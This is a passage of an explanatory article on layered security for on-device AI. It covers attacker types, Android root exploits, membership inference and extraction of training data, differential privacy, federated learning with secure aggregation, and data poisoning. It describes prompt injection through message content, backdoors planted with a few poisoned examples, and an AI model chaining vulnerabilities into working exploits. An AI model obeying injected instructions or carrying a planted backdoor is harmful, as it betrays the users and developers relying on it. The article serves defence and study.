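# Layered security for on-device AI: protecting training data, model weights, inference and user privacy

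## What has to be protected on the device, and from whom?

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone, computer or embedded device instead of on a company's server. It uses a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Phones now have processors built for inference, such as Apple's Neural Engine and Qualcomm's Hexagon, and Google's Gemma 4 family includes two versions for mobile devices, E2B and E4B. Local inference lets private data stay on the device, avoids the delay of contacting a server, and works without a network.

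Running a model on the device can expose both the company's model and the user's data. When a company keeps its model on a server, it controls the machine, and outsiders can only send inputs and see the outputs (black-box access). Once the company ships the model inside an app, everyone who installs the app has a copy of the file and, with enough effort, may be able to read the model's structure and weights (white-box access). The user's data is at risk because the messages and photographs that the model processes are on a device that also runs many other companies' apps.

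### One request, from message to summary

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a review of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides these AI systems into four layers. When a user taps a button to summarise a long message, the request passes through all four.

The message enters through the input interface. Code called a tokeniser then cuts the text into fragments and replaces each one with a number. For a photograph, the equivalent step resizes the picture and adjusts its colour values. All later steps work on these numbers, so if someone has tampered with the text before this point, or with the conversion code, the change carries through to the result.

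The numbers then go to the model, which the app stores as a file in a format such as Google's LiteRT or Apple's Core ML. The file holds the network's structure, its weights, a description of the inputs it accepts, and extras such as a vocabulary. Developers usually quantise the weights, storing each with fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. Some also encrypt the file, but the phone has to decrypt it before it can run the model.

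Software called the runtime loads the model. It reserves memory for the input, the output and the intermediate values, and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics processor or a neural processing unit (a chip specialised for AI). A language model writes its summary one fragment at a time, so the runtime caches some intermediate values to avoid reprocessing the whole message for each new fragment. Those values derive from the message, so the cache is also private data.

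The last layer, hardware isolation, determines where all this happens. The work can run in the normal environment, which includes the main operating system, its apps and the accelerators they use. It can also run in a secure area, where hardware isolates memory and processing so that the main operating system cannot read or change them, or be divided between the two. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run models in a secure area.

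By the time the summary appears on the screen, the device has held the message as text, numbers, cached values and a shorter text. It has held the weights as a file, as decrypted data in memory and perhaps as another copy prepared for an accelerator. A defence that covers only one of these forms leaves the others exposed. Encrypting the model file, the most obvious precaution, protects only the stored weights.

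### Four things worth protecting

Security engineers want any asset to have three properties: secrecy (only authorized people can read it), integrity (nobody can change it without permission) and availability (it works when someone needs it). On-device AI has four assets, and the three properties mean something different for each.

| Asset | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nobody can recover a person's record from the model, or tell that it was in the training set | Nobody can slip in records that plant hidden behaviour | The developer can still gather and use the data that training needs |
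| Model weights | Nobody can copy them without permission | The phone runs the weights that the developer released | Legitimate users can load and run the model |
| Inference process | Other software cannot read the intermediate values | Nobody can alter the preprocessing, the calculation or the output | Answers arrive promptly and do not drain the battery |
| User's data | Only the user, and software the user has allowed, can read messages, prompts and summaries | The model works on the message that really arrived | The user can still reach the data after a crash or a lockout |

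Training data needs protection even though it may never have been on the phone, because the weights stored there can retain traces of it. Keeping the weights secret protects the developer's investment and also helps prevent attacks on the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues point out that several of these attacks depend on access to the model's internals, so a thief who copies a model can also use the copy to work out how to fool it.

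Availability has had the least research. Huang and colleagues found one experiment on phone processors, in which poisoned training examples made a model run slower and use more power while its accuracy held up. The attack defeats a shortcut that only some accelerators use, so it may not work on a different phone. Huang and colleagues add a fourth aim, accountability, for cases where prevention has failed. The developer of a stolen model should be able to prove whose it is.

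### The tools that phones already have

Most defences for on-device AI build on a few older tools. One is encryption of stored data, which scrambles files so that only software with the right key can read them. The hard part is protecting the key. *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), a technical overview from the Italian digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, explains how Android phones do this. A small program called Gatekeeper, inside the secure area, checks the PIN and limits the rate of guesses. If the PIN is right, Gatekeeper issues a signed token, and another program, Keymaster, will not use certain keys without one. This encryption protects a phone that is locked or switched off, but does little for data that an app has open.

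A digital signature shows who made a file and that nobody has changed it since. The developer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature doesn't hide the file's contents, so a signed model file is as easy to copy as an unsigned one.

Secure boot uses signatures to check the phone's own software. It begins with code that the manufacturer permanently stores in the chip. That code checks the next program before starting it, and each program then checks the one after it, up to the operating system. A phone with a locked bootloader will not start an operating system that fails the check.

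After the phone has started, app sandboxes keep programs apart. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes the three mechanisms that Android combines to do this. Each app runs under its own user identity, so ordinary file permissions shut it out of other apps' data. A system-wide policy called SELinux lists the files, devices and sockets that an app may use. A filter called seccomp blocks some of the requests that an app can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Together they put most of the kernel out of reach, but some of it has to stay open. Every app can reach the graphics driver, because apps need the graphics processor to draw on the screen. On some chipsets, apps can also reach the interface to the neural processing unit. A hostile app can therefore target some of the hardware that makes local AI fast.

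The secure area is there in case those walls fail. On most phones it relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the chip into a normal world and a secure world. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. Phone makers built the secure world for small jobs such as checking PINs, and running a large model there takes special engineering. Some devices can also create a secure area called a protected virtual machine, using a small hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system. Expensive phones add a separate security chip, such as Google's Titan M2 or Apple's Secure Enclave, with its own processor and key storage. Osservatorio Nessuno warns that on a phone without such a chip, an attacker who breaks into the secure area needs nothing more to extract or bypass the keys that depend on the PIN.

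Attestation lets a remote server check a phone before trusting it. The server sends a random number, and the phone returns it with a description of its hardware and software, signed with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. A developer could use this to send the decryption key for a model only to phones that pass. Attestation shows which software the phone started with, but an attacker could still exploit a flaw in that software later.

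### Five kinds of attacker

The attacker with the least access can only send content. The message summariser is exposed to this attacker because the sender writes its input. A stranger can put instructions in a message in the hope that the model will follow them, an attack called prompt injection. Huang and colleagues consider control over a model's inputs a strong and rather impractical assumption, since users normally choose what their phones process. That is fair for the image classifiers that dominate the research they reviewed, where an attacker would have to get a doctored picture in front of the victim's camera, but it fits the summariser badly. They list prompt injection among the dangers of on-device language models and say that research on phone AI has hardly begun to examine such models.

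A sender can also attack the software around the model. In April 2025 Samsung fixed a flaw in its image decoder that attackers had used against people in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. Notebookcheck reports that Samsung has since patched separate flaws in the same component. Calif's *WeWorm* (September 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses a call to take over the victim's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and then calls the victim's friends. The takeover happens while the phone is still ringing, according to TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has fixed the flaw, and nobody has reported a real attack.

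A malicious app starts with more access because it already runs on the phone, though inside the sandbox. If it escapes, it may gain root access, meaning full control of the operating system. It can then read whatever the normal environment holds, including decrypted weights, the user's message and the cache. Huang and colleagues treat spying on live inference as demanding when the target is another person, but much more practical when people run the app on a phone they have prepared themselves.

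A thief or a forensic examiner holds the device but lacks the PIN. Osservatorio Nessuno describes the obstacles they face: the boot chain, the secure area, the separate security chip if there is one, and the drivers for whatever plugs into the phone. AI assistants can offer a way around these obstacles. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This Android lock screen bug lets anyone text using Gemini*, reported a flaw that let anyone holding a locked Android phone send text and WhatsApp messages through Google's assistant without the PIN.

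For model theft, the attacker to plan for is the device's owner, who has the PIN and unlimited time and can install any tool. Huang and colleagues rate attacks on the model file as often more practical because developers deliver the file to devices that an attacker can control. They also caution that an attacker who has the file still has more to do. The file may use custom encryption or an unusual format, and altering it on one's own phone does not affect anyone else's.

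### How readily the operating system falls

Much of the case for a secure area depends on the assumption that an attacker can take over the main operating system. Maar's research, published on 31 August 2026, supports that assumption. Maar gained root access from an ordinary Android app on phones from several manufacturers by attacking the code that those companies add to Android. The shared Linux kernel has been audited for years and chip drivers vary by chipset, whereas a manufacturer tends to use its own additions across its whole range. The flaws let an app keep access to a page of physical memory after the kernel has freed it for other uses. Many of the kernel's defences hide memory addresses or check that a program follows its intended path, and these do not apply to this kind of access.

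Calif, Maar's employer, says the work took a few weeks. The attacks succeeded on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, a Galaxy S26, a Xiaomi 17, an Oppo Find X9 Ultra and a OnePlus Ace 6 Ultra, all running the manufacturers' July 2026 software with locked bootloaders. Maar says the attacks cover Samsung's flagships from at least the S23 to the S26, most of Xiaomi's mid-range and higher-end phones, and recent flagships from Oppo, OnePlus and Realme. Secure boot was working on the test phones, but it didn't stop the attacks because they begin after the phone has started genuine software.

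Software added to protect a device can itself make the device vulnerable. Samsung's Knox security framework includes a component meant to stop unauthorised programs from running. SecurityWeek's *Eight-Year-Old Samsung KNOX Flaw Exposed Millions of Galaxy Devices to Kernel Attacks* describes a serious flaw in that component that affected Galaxy phones from the S9 to the S25.

AI is making such flaws easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built against Chrome, Safari, Android's lock screen, Windows and Linux. Several of the attacks chained separate flaws. The Android attack copied photos and other data from a locked phone over a USB cable, and the Safari attack let a malicious website read data from other sites where the user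 had signed in. Both were developed in a laboratory, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that vendors have patched all five.

Scanning now finds possible software flaws faster than people review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Phone makers are already issuing large batches of fixes. Samsung's updates fixed 56 vulnerabilities in August 2026 and 90 in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Samsung’s September Update*.

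Criminals also use such attacks, usually later and on older software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that turned up first with a customer of a surveillance company, then with suspected Russian spies and finally on fake Chinese finance websites. The kit's last users searched victims' notes for phrases such as "bank account" and their images for QR codes. The kit worked on iOS 13 to 17.2.1 but does not work on the current version.

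An up-to-date phone is much harder to attack than a neglected one, and most users will never face an attacker as skilled as Maar. But a developer with a million installations will have some on out-of-date phones, and breaking into just one is enough to leak the model. Root access to the main system does not by itself open the secure area, so designers have reason to store the most valuable secrets there or keep them off the phone.

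### Whose security?

Some of these tools protect the user, others protect the developer's model from the user, and the same hardware often does both. A secure area that keeps a thief from guessing the PIN can also keep owners from reading a model on their own phone. A locked bootloader prevents anyone, including the owner, from installing a doctored or different operating system.

Some phone owners look for ways around manufacturers' restrictions on root access. Manufacturers have increasingly blocked that access, as Android Authority noted in May 2026 when it reported a root exploit for some Galaxy S26 models. An app called Root My Galaxy gives owners of several recent Samsung flagships temporary root access, though Android Authority says it does not work on the S26. Owners of some other phones with Qualcomm's newest chip have found a way to unlock the bootloader, and most of the instructions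 in circulation tell them to stay offline and skip updates, according to Android Authority. An owner who skips updates to keep control of the phone also leaves it with flaws that the next update would have fixed, which a thief or a malicious app could exploit.

Measures that protect the developer can also disadvantage users. If nobody outside the company can inspect a model, users have to take on trust how it treats their private messages. A service that requires attestation can turn away a customer just because they run a custom operating system. A designer has to decide, for each layer of the summary request, which attacker to stop and whom to protect.

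| Layer | Main threat | Attacker best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Input interface | Hidden instructions or doctored images steer the output | Someone who sends content |
| Model file | Copying or altering the weights | The owner, or anyone who installs the app |
| Runtime | Reading decrypted weights, messages and cached values from memory | Malware with root access, or the owner |
| Hardware isolation | A flaw in the boot chain or the secure area exposes the keys | A thief or forensic examiner with specialist tools |

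## How is training data protected?

A developer who ships a model to phones also ships whatever the weights retain of the training data. That data may include emails, medical notes or photographs from people who have never used the app. Secure boot and encrypted storage cannot protect those people once somebody has copied the model, because the copied weights still contain what was retained. Most of the protection has to come earlier, while the developer collects the data and trains the model.

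### What a copied model gives away

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained on a cancer clinic's patient records, finding that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. The attack works because training adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable, so a model usually predicts them slightly better than similar examples it wasn't trained on.

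An attacker needs a way to measure that difference. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) point out in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* that most methods rely on the probability a model assigns to each word fragment, which closed commercial services don't reveal. Their method estimates these probabilities from text alone. On three commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat, it identified an average of 42% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Someone who has the weights can calculate the exact probabilities as often as they like, unobserved. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), another work on membership inference, treats access to a model's internals as rarely realistic for commercial services, but such access is normal for a model inside an app.

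Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how much an attacker can learn from those probabilities. They fine-tuned several language models, which means training existing models further on a smaller dataset. They ran each passage through the fine-tuned model and the original, and looked only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. At those places, fine-tuning had still raised the probability of the correct fragment if the passage was in the training set. They scored each passage by dividing the total upward change by the total downward change.

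On news text, the attack identified 82.6% of the training passages for GPT-2, a small older model, and 99.0% for the seven-billion-weight Llama-2, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of passages outside the training data. The attack needs the original model for comparison, which is easy to get if the developer started from a public one such as Gemma. The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights, the rates fell to 1.5% and 17.6%.

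White-box access also lets an attacker experiment on the model. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) test whether an example was in the training data by changing the weights slightly to make it less probable, then measuring how far the model's internal values shift. They report that this works better than methods that use only the model's outputs. However, their comparison examples were facts from after the model's training or deliberately wrong answers, so the test may partly have detected unfamiliar or false statements. They also note that many attacks on large pretrained models do barely better than guessing when the training and non-training text come from the same source. The data most at risk is therefore the smaller, often private dataset that a developer uses for fine-tuning.

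Model inversion reconstructs training data. If a face-recognition model has one output for each enrolled person, an attacker with the weights can start from a random image, calculate which pixel changes would raise one person's score, and repeat until a face appears. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate each change from many queries. The reconstructed face is often closer to an average of the person's photographs than to any one of them. A related attack reconstructs a user's input from intermediate values that a phone sends to a server. Researchers have tested few of these attacks on real devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) found 17 experimental papers on attacking local models that met its criteria, and classed only two as attacks on data privacy.

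Language models can also leak training text word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights encode a passage so that the model gives it a very high probability, from extraction, where someone gets the passage out. A common test supplies the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a training passage and checks whether the model produces the next 50. Chatbot training makes models recite training text less often, but the text remains encoded in the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how further fine-tuning brought pieces of *New York Times* articles out of ChatGPT. That experiment used a service that OpenAI controls, whereas anyone with a local copy of a model can fine-tune it on anything.

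### How often a secret has to appear

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether training data could be extracted from four models with one to two billion weights, small enough for a phone. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples. Each of these secrets appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After fine-tuning the models with LoRA, they gave each one the text that came before a secret and counted a success if the secret appeared in the reply. They repeated the training three times for each model.

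The models produced almost none of the secrets that appeared only once in the training data. Of those that appeared five times, Llama 3.2 1B produced 16.4% and Gemma 2 2B produced 46.9%. At ten appearances, they produced 64.4% and 88.1%. Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma 1B produced almost none until 20 appearances, but at 50 they produced 61.7% and 45.8%. LoRA therefore does little to protect a phone number that recurs across a customer's emails, even though it made membership very hard to detect in the tests by Ilić and colleagues.

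The training settings also affected whether models revealed secrets that appeared only once. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose each model's settings to get the best performance on its tasks. Gemma 3 then produced an average of 29.8% of the secrets it had trained on once, though the figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma produced 95.8% of those it had trained on ten times. Google had pretrained VaultGemma with a formal privacy guarantee, but that guarantee covers only the pretraining data.

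Removing duplicates before training would help, but it can't catch every case, since a person's details may recur in differently worded records. Noor and colleagues also found that membership scores were a poor guide to which secrets could be extracted, so a developer has to attempt extraction to find out.

### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a developer releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a training procedure M that includes some randomness. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard condition, which must hold for every set S of possible results:

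Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

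The formula limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an attacker has the finished model and starts with odds of 1 to 1 that Anna's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply those odds by the ratio of the probability of getting this model with Anna's record to the probability of getting it without her record. Under pure differential privacy, that ratio is at most e^ε, so the odds can rise to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The maximum is lower for an attacker who starts with a weaker suspicion.

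| ε | Ceiling if the attacker starts at 50% | Ceiling if the attacker starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

At ε = 1, the attacker remains quite uncertain. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows the attacker to be nearly certain, yet privacy budgets of this size are common in language model research. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 8 and 16. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating such privacy claims. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, NIST warns in them that values above about 10 may not meaningfully protect people, especially those with unusual data.

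The ceiling applies to an attacker who knows everything except whether Anna's record was included, and who sees the most revealing outcome the formula allows. Real attacks fall short of it by varying amounts. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small research model, and scored membership attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their stronger attack, which trains a comparison model on similar data, scored 0.98 to 1.00 on average without privacy protection. At ε = 8, it scored 0.73 on data unlike the pretraining data and 0.78 on data that resembled it. A weaker attack scored only 0.51 and 0.55 at the same ε, so a developer who ran only that attack would think the model much safer.

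The exact scores need some caution because, at ε = 0.1, the stronger attack still averaged 0.61 and 0.64, above the formula's cap of about 0.525 when δ is negligible. The excess must come from something other than one record's permitted influence, possibly chance, differences between the two groups of text or a fault in the private training.

### Training with clipping and noise

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient (the change to the weights that would most reduce the error on them) and moves the weights a small step in that direction. It repeats this thousands of times. Differentially private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, changes what happens within each step:

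1. The software picks a batch at random and calculates a separate gradient for every example in it.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is already short enough and stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to C. One example can move the total by no more than C, so noise on that scale makes it hard to tell whether the example was there.
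4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much of the budget the training has used so far. The developer either stops when the budget runs out or calculates in advance how much noise the planned number of steps requires.

The accountant uses a property called composition to combine the privacy losses from many steps into one total. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains a second property, which matters even more on a phone: no later calculation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The original limit on privacy loss therefore still holds if the developer quantises the weights, or if a thief analyses them or fine-tunes them on other data.

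*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticises the use of DP-SGD for hosted chatbots. DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the weights, so a company that reveals only outputs accepts its drawbacks for protection it doesn't need. On-device models do need this protection because the weights are on customers' phones.

Protecting training data reduces the model's accuracy, as the results from Noor and colleagues show. The last two columns of this table give accuracy on a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

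| Model | Secrets recovered after 50 appearances: ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone delayed extraction for two of the models but failed against heavy repetition, and it made the problem worse for Gemma 3. When noise was also added, none of 9,600 attempts recovered a secret, and neither did ten random tries at each secret. But VaultGemma did no better than guessing on the sentence test. The batch size of 64 may explain part of this drop in performance. Noise with a width of 1 in the total shrinks to about 0.016 when averaged over 64 examples, and to about 0.0002 over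 4,096. Private training therefore works much better with very large batches, which need more data and computing power.

Tuning the settings for each model recovered some of the accuracy. Gemma 2 scored 79.2% at ε = 5, against 87.2% without privacy, though Llama 3.2 still fell from 79.5% to 47.2%. Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered no model's score by more than about two points on this test. For these models, most of the accuracy loss came from adopting private training at all, so a developer who accepts that loss has good reason to choose the smaller budget. For models trained privately from scratch, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) puts the performance of language models at ε = 2 about five years behind that of non-private ones.

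The zero in the table is a test result, not a guarantee. The test's attackers could only send prompts, and Noor and colleagues say that stronger attacks might still find something. The formal guarantee also covers only one training example at a time. For someone whose phone number is in 50 examples, the budgets add up to 50 × 5 = 250, and e^250 is too large a bound to be useful. To give each person a guarantee, a developer has to clip and count all of that person's examples together, which is called user-level privacy. This is easier when each person's data is already on a separate device.

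### Training without collecting the data

Federated learning keeps training data on users' phones. A server sends the current model to a group of phones, and each phone trains it on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round with a different group. Google introduced the method in 2017 and has used it to suggest words and emoji in its keyboard, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022).

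The raw messages never leave the phone, but the update is computed from them and can reveal a good deal about them. For example, a simple unit in a network might multiply two inputs by two weights and add a third number, the bias. For one training example, the gradient for each weight equals that weight's input times an error term, and the gradient for the bias is the error term alone. If the phone sends gradients of 0.6 and 1.0 for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, the server can divide the weight gradients by 0.2 to recover the inputs, 3 and 5. When an update combines many examples, the server has to search for inputs that would have produced the same update, and the results are less exact. Some language models can leak text more simply because they keep a separate row of input weights for each word fragment. A basic training step changes only the rows for fragments in the text, so the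 update shows which fragments the user typed.

*Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines a server that tries to recognise people from their updates. The study used five public datasets, each of 8 to 36 people wearing sensors or carrying phones while walking, sitting or climbing stairs, and treated each person as one device. The server picked a target and saved every model that the target's device uploaded. It already had some recordings known to be the target's and some from other people. It ran both sets through the saved models and trained a classifier on the difference in the outputs.

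The final test mixed equal numbers of new recordings from the target and from one or two other people, so guessing would be right half the time. After many rounds of training, the server was right 66% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list 92% in their review as the accuracy of membership inference on activity data, but that is the best result from 40 combinations. The server first needs samples of the target's movements. It then decides whether further recordings come from the same person, regardless of whether the device trained on them. The result therefore doesn't show that a server could pick an unknown person out of a crowd.

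Developers often try to reduce membership leaks by discouraging overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, but the study shows that this can fail. Its models barely overfitted and still leaked, because people move differently. Two standard measures against overfitting made little difference overall, and the 92% result came from a model that used both. The attack depends on seeing one device's model separately from everyone else's.

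### Adding up updates that nobody can read

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the total of many updates without learning any single one. Suppose three phones, A, B and C, have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the server needs the total, 12. All calculations are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 20, A and C choose 35, and B and C choose 50.

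| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 20 + 35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 50 | 37 |
| C | 1 | − 35 − 50 | 16 |

The server receives 59, 37 and 16, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100. This is the sum of the updates, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Each number on its own could come from any update. In a real system, an update may contain millions of numbers. A phone masks each of them, and generates the masks it shares with another phone from a short key that both hold.

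If C loses its connection before sending, the masks it shared with A and B remain in the total and spoil it. Protocols therefore have phones hold pieces of one another's keys, so that those still connected can help remove the leftover masks. This takes several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026) say in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the need to keep phones online for so long has limited the use of secure aggregation, even though Google has deployed two generations of it at scale.

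A new protocol, published in May 2026, needs only one message from each phone. The server can add up the encrypted contributions but can decrypt only the total, which by then includes noise for differential privacy. Small committees of phones hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt it. The server does its part in a secure area, and outsiders can use attestation to check the software running there. Android's SafetyCore supports features that protect users from unwanted content, and Google is using the protocol to collect statistics on how well SafetyCore works on people's phones. Google has not yet announced that it uses the protocol to train models.

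Even when the individual updates are hidden, their total can reveal what one phone sent. If the server ran the example again without C and the other two sent the same numbers, the total would fall from 12 to 11, and the server would know that C had contributed 1. A dishonest server could also fill a round with fake phones whose updates it already knows, then subtract those updates from the total. Even if everyone is honest, the finished model may have memorised something that one user typed. Differential privacy addresses all of these problems by limiting how much any one phone can change the total, while secure aggregation protects the individual updates as they are combined.

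### Google's keyboard

The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which trains small language models to predict the next word. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, dates Gboard's first model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, a Spanish one, to February 2022. By February 2023, Google was using private training for typing features in languages including French, German, Portuguese and several kinds of English, and required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained with federated learning. The guarantee is user-level, so it covers everything a person's phone contributes to the training.

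*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than 20 models. Standard DP-SGD relies on picking examples at random, which is hard to do when phones are only available some of the time. Gboard therefore uses DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random selection, and limits how often each phone takes part.

Google states its guarantees with another measure, ρ, which is between 0.2 and 2 for these models and was 0.81 for the first Spanish one. A standard conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With δ at one in ten billion, small enough for a service with a vast number of users, the range corresponds to an ε of about 4.5 to 15.6, and the Spanish model's ε is about 9.4. Averaged over all outcomes, even the best possible attacker who started at 50% would be right about the Spanish model roughly 74% of the time. The ceiling calculated earlier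 makes the guarantee look much weaker because it allows for the most revealing outcomes, which bell-curve noise makes rare.

Only two of these models also used secure aggregation. For the rest, a Google server received individual updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* says the service combines these updates immediately, keeps no record of individual ones and restricts staff access through code reviews and approval by several people. Users have to trust Google to follow those rules. Google has since begun moving some of this work into server hardware that outsiders can check. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes such a system for finding new words that users type, and says the same framework can also train models.

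Good public data reduces the accuracy lost to privacy noise, because a model pretrained on it has less to learn from noisy private updates. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to rewrite public text to resemble what people type on phones. Pretraining on this text raised next-word accuracy on real Gboard data by a relative 19.0% and 22.8% over pretraining on a standard public dataset. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, reported that this kind of synthetic data can improve both small and large language models for the keyboard.

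### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

Training data also has to be genuine. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training set to change what the model learns. The attacker may want to cause general errors or create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model file. A backdoor may need very few training examples, because nothing else in the data contradicts what the model learns from them about a rare trigger. An extraction experiment by Noor and colleagues gives an idea of the scale, though it wasn't a study of poisoning. Ten copies of a line among more than 83,000 examples were usually enough to make Gemma 2 complete it with a chosen email address or phone number.

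Provenance checks make it harder to slip poisoned examples into training data. The developer records where each item came from and stores a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the item does. Before training, software recalculates the hashes and rejects anything that has changed, which catches tampering with a web page or shared dataset after the developer reviewed it. The checks can't catch an item that was poisoned from the start, and a signature on a dataset proves only who supplied it. Developers can also limit how much they take from any one contributor, and find and thin out clusters of near-identical examples, which also removes some of the repetition that leads to memorisation.

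In federated learning, the developer can't review the training data, and any phone could be used to poison the model. An owner with root access can feed the training software false data or send an invented update. Suppose four phones send genuine updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for one weight, and a fifth sends a false update of 10. The false update raises the average from 0.2 to 2.16.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a method that limits the effect of any one extreme value. The median of those five numbers is 0.2. Limiting every update to 0.5 before averaging gives 0.26, and private training already includes that kind of clipping. The median fails once most of the phones are hostile, which is a real danger if an attacker can easily simulate thousands of them, although attestation can make that harder. An attacker can also get around either method by keeping each update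 within the normal range and pushing in the same direction for many rounds. An honest phone's update may also be an outlier, for example because its owner types in a language that few others use, and a filter that discards outliers will discard that update too.

Robust aggregation also conflicts with secure aggregation. To take a median, the server has to see the separate updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the masking example, the server couldn't tell whether the 37 from phone B hid an update of 7 or 70. The server can't clip the updates either, so it has to rely on each phone to clip its own, which a hostile phone won't do.

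Designers have several ways to ease the conflict between hiding updates and checking them, but each has drawbacks. A phone can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the size limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. This takes extra computation and does not stop small, well-aimed changes. The server can instead add up updates in small groups and compare the totals, but smaller groups hide less about each member.

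A secure area on the server could also decrypt the updates, inspect them and release only the filtered total. Users would then depend on the hardware, and Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find new side channels in it, which leak information through timing and other physical effects of a computation. Their protocol never decrypts single contributions, even inside the secure area. This protects users if the hardware fails, but it also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. Inspection may therefore suit a developer who expects thousands of hostile phones better than one whose users mainly fear the server.

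### Removing data after training

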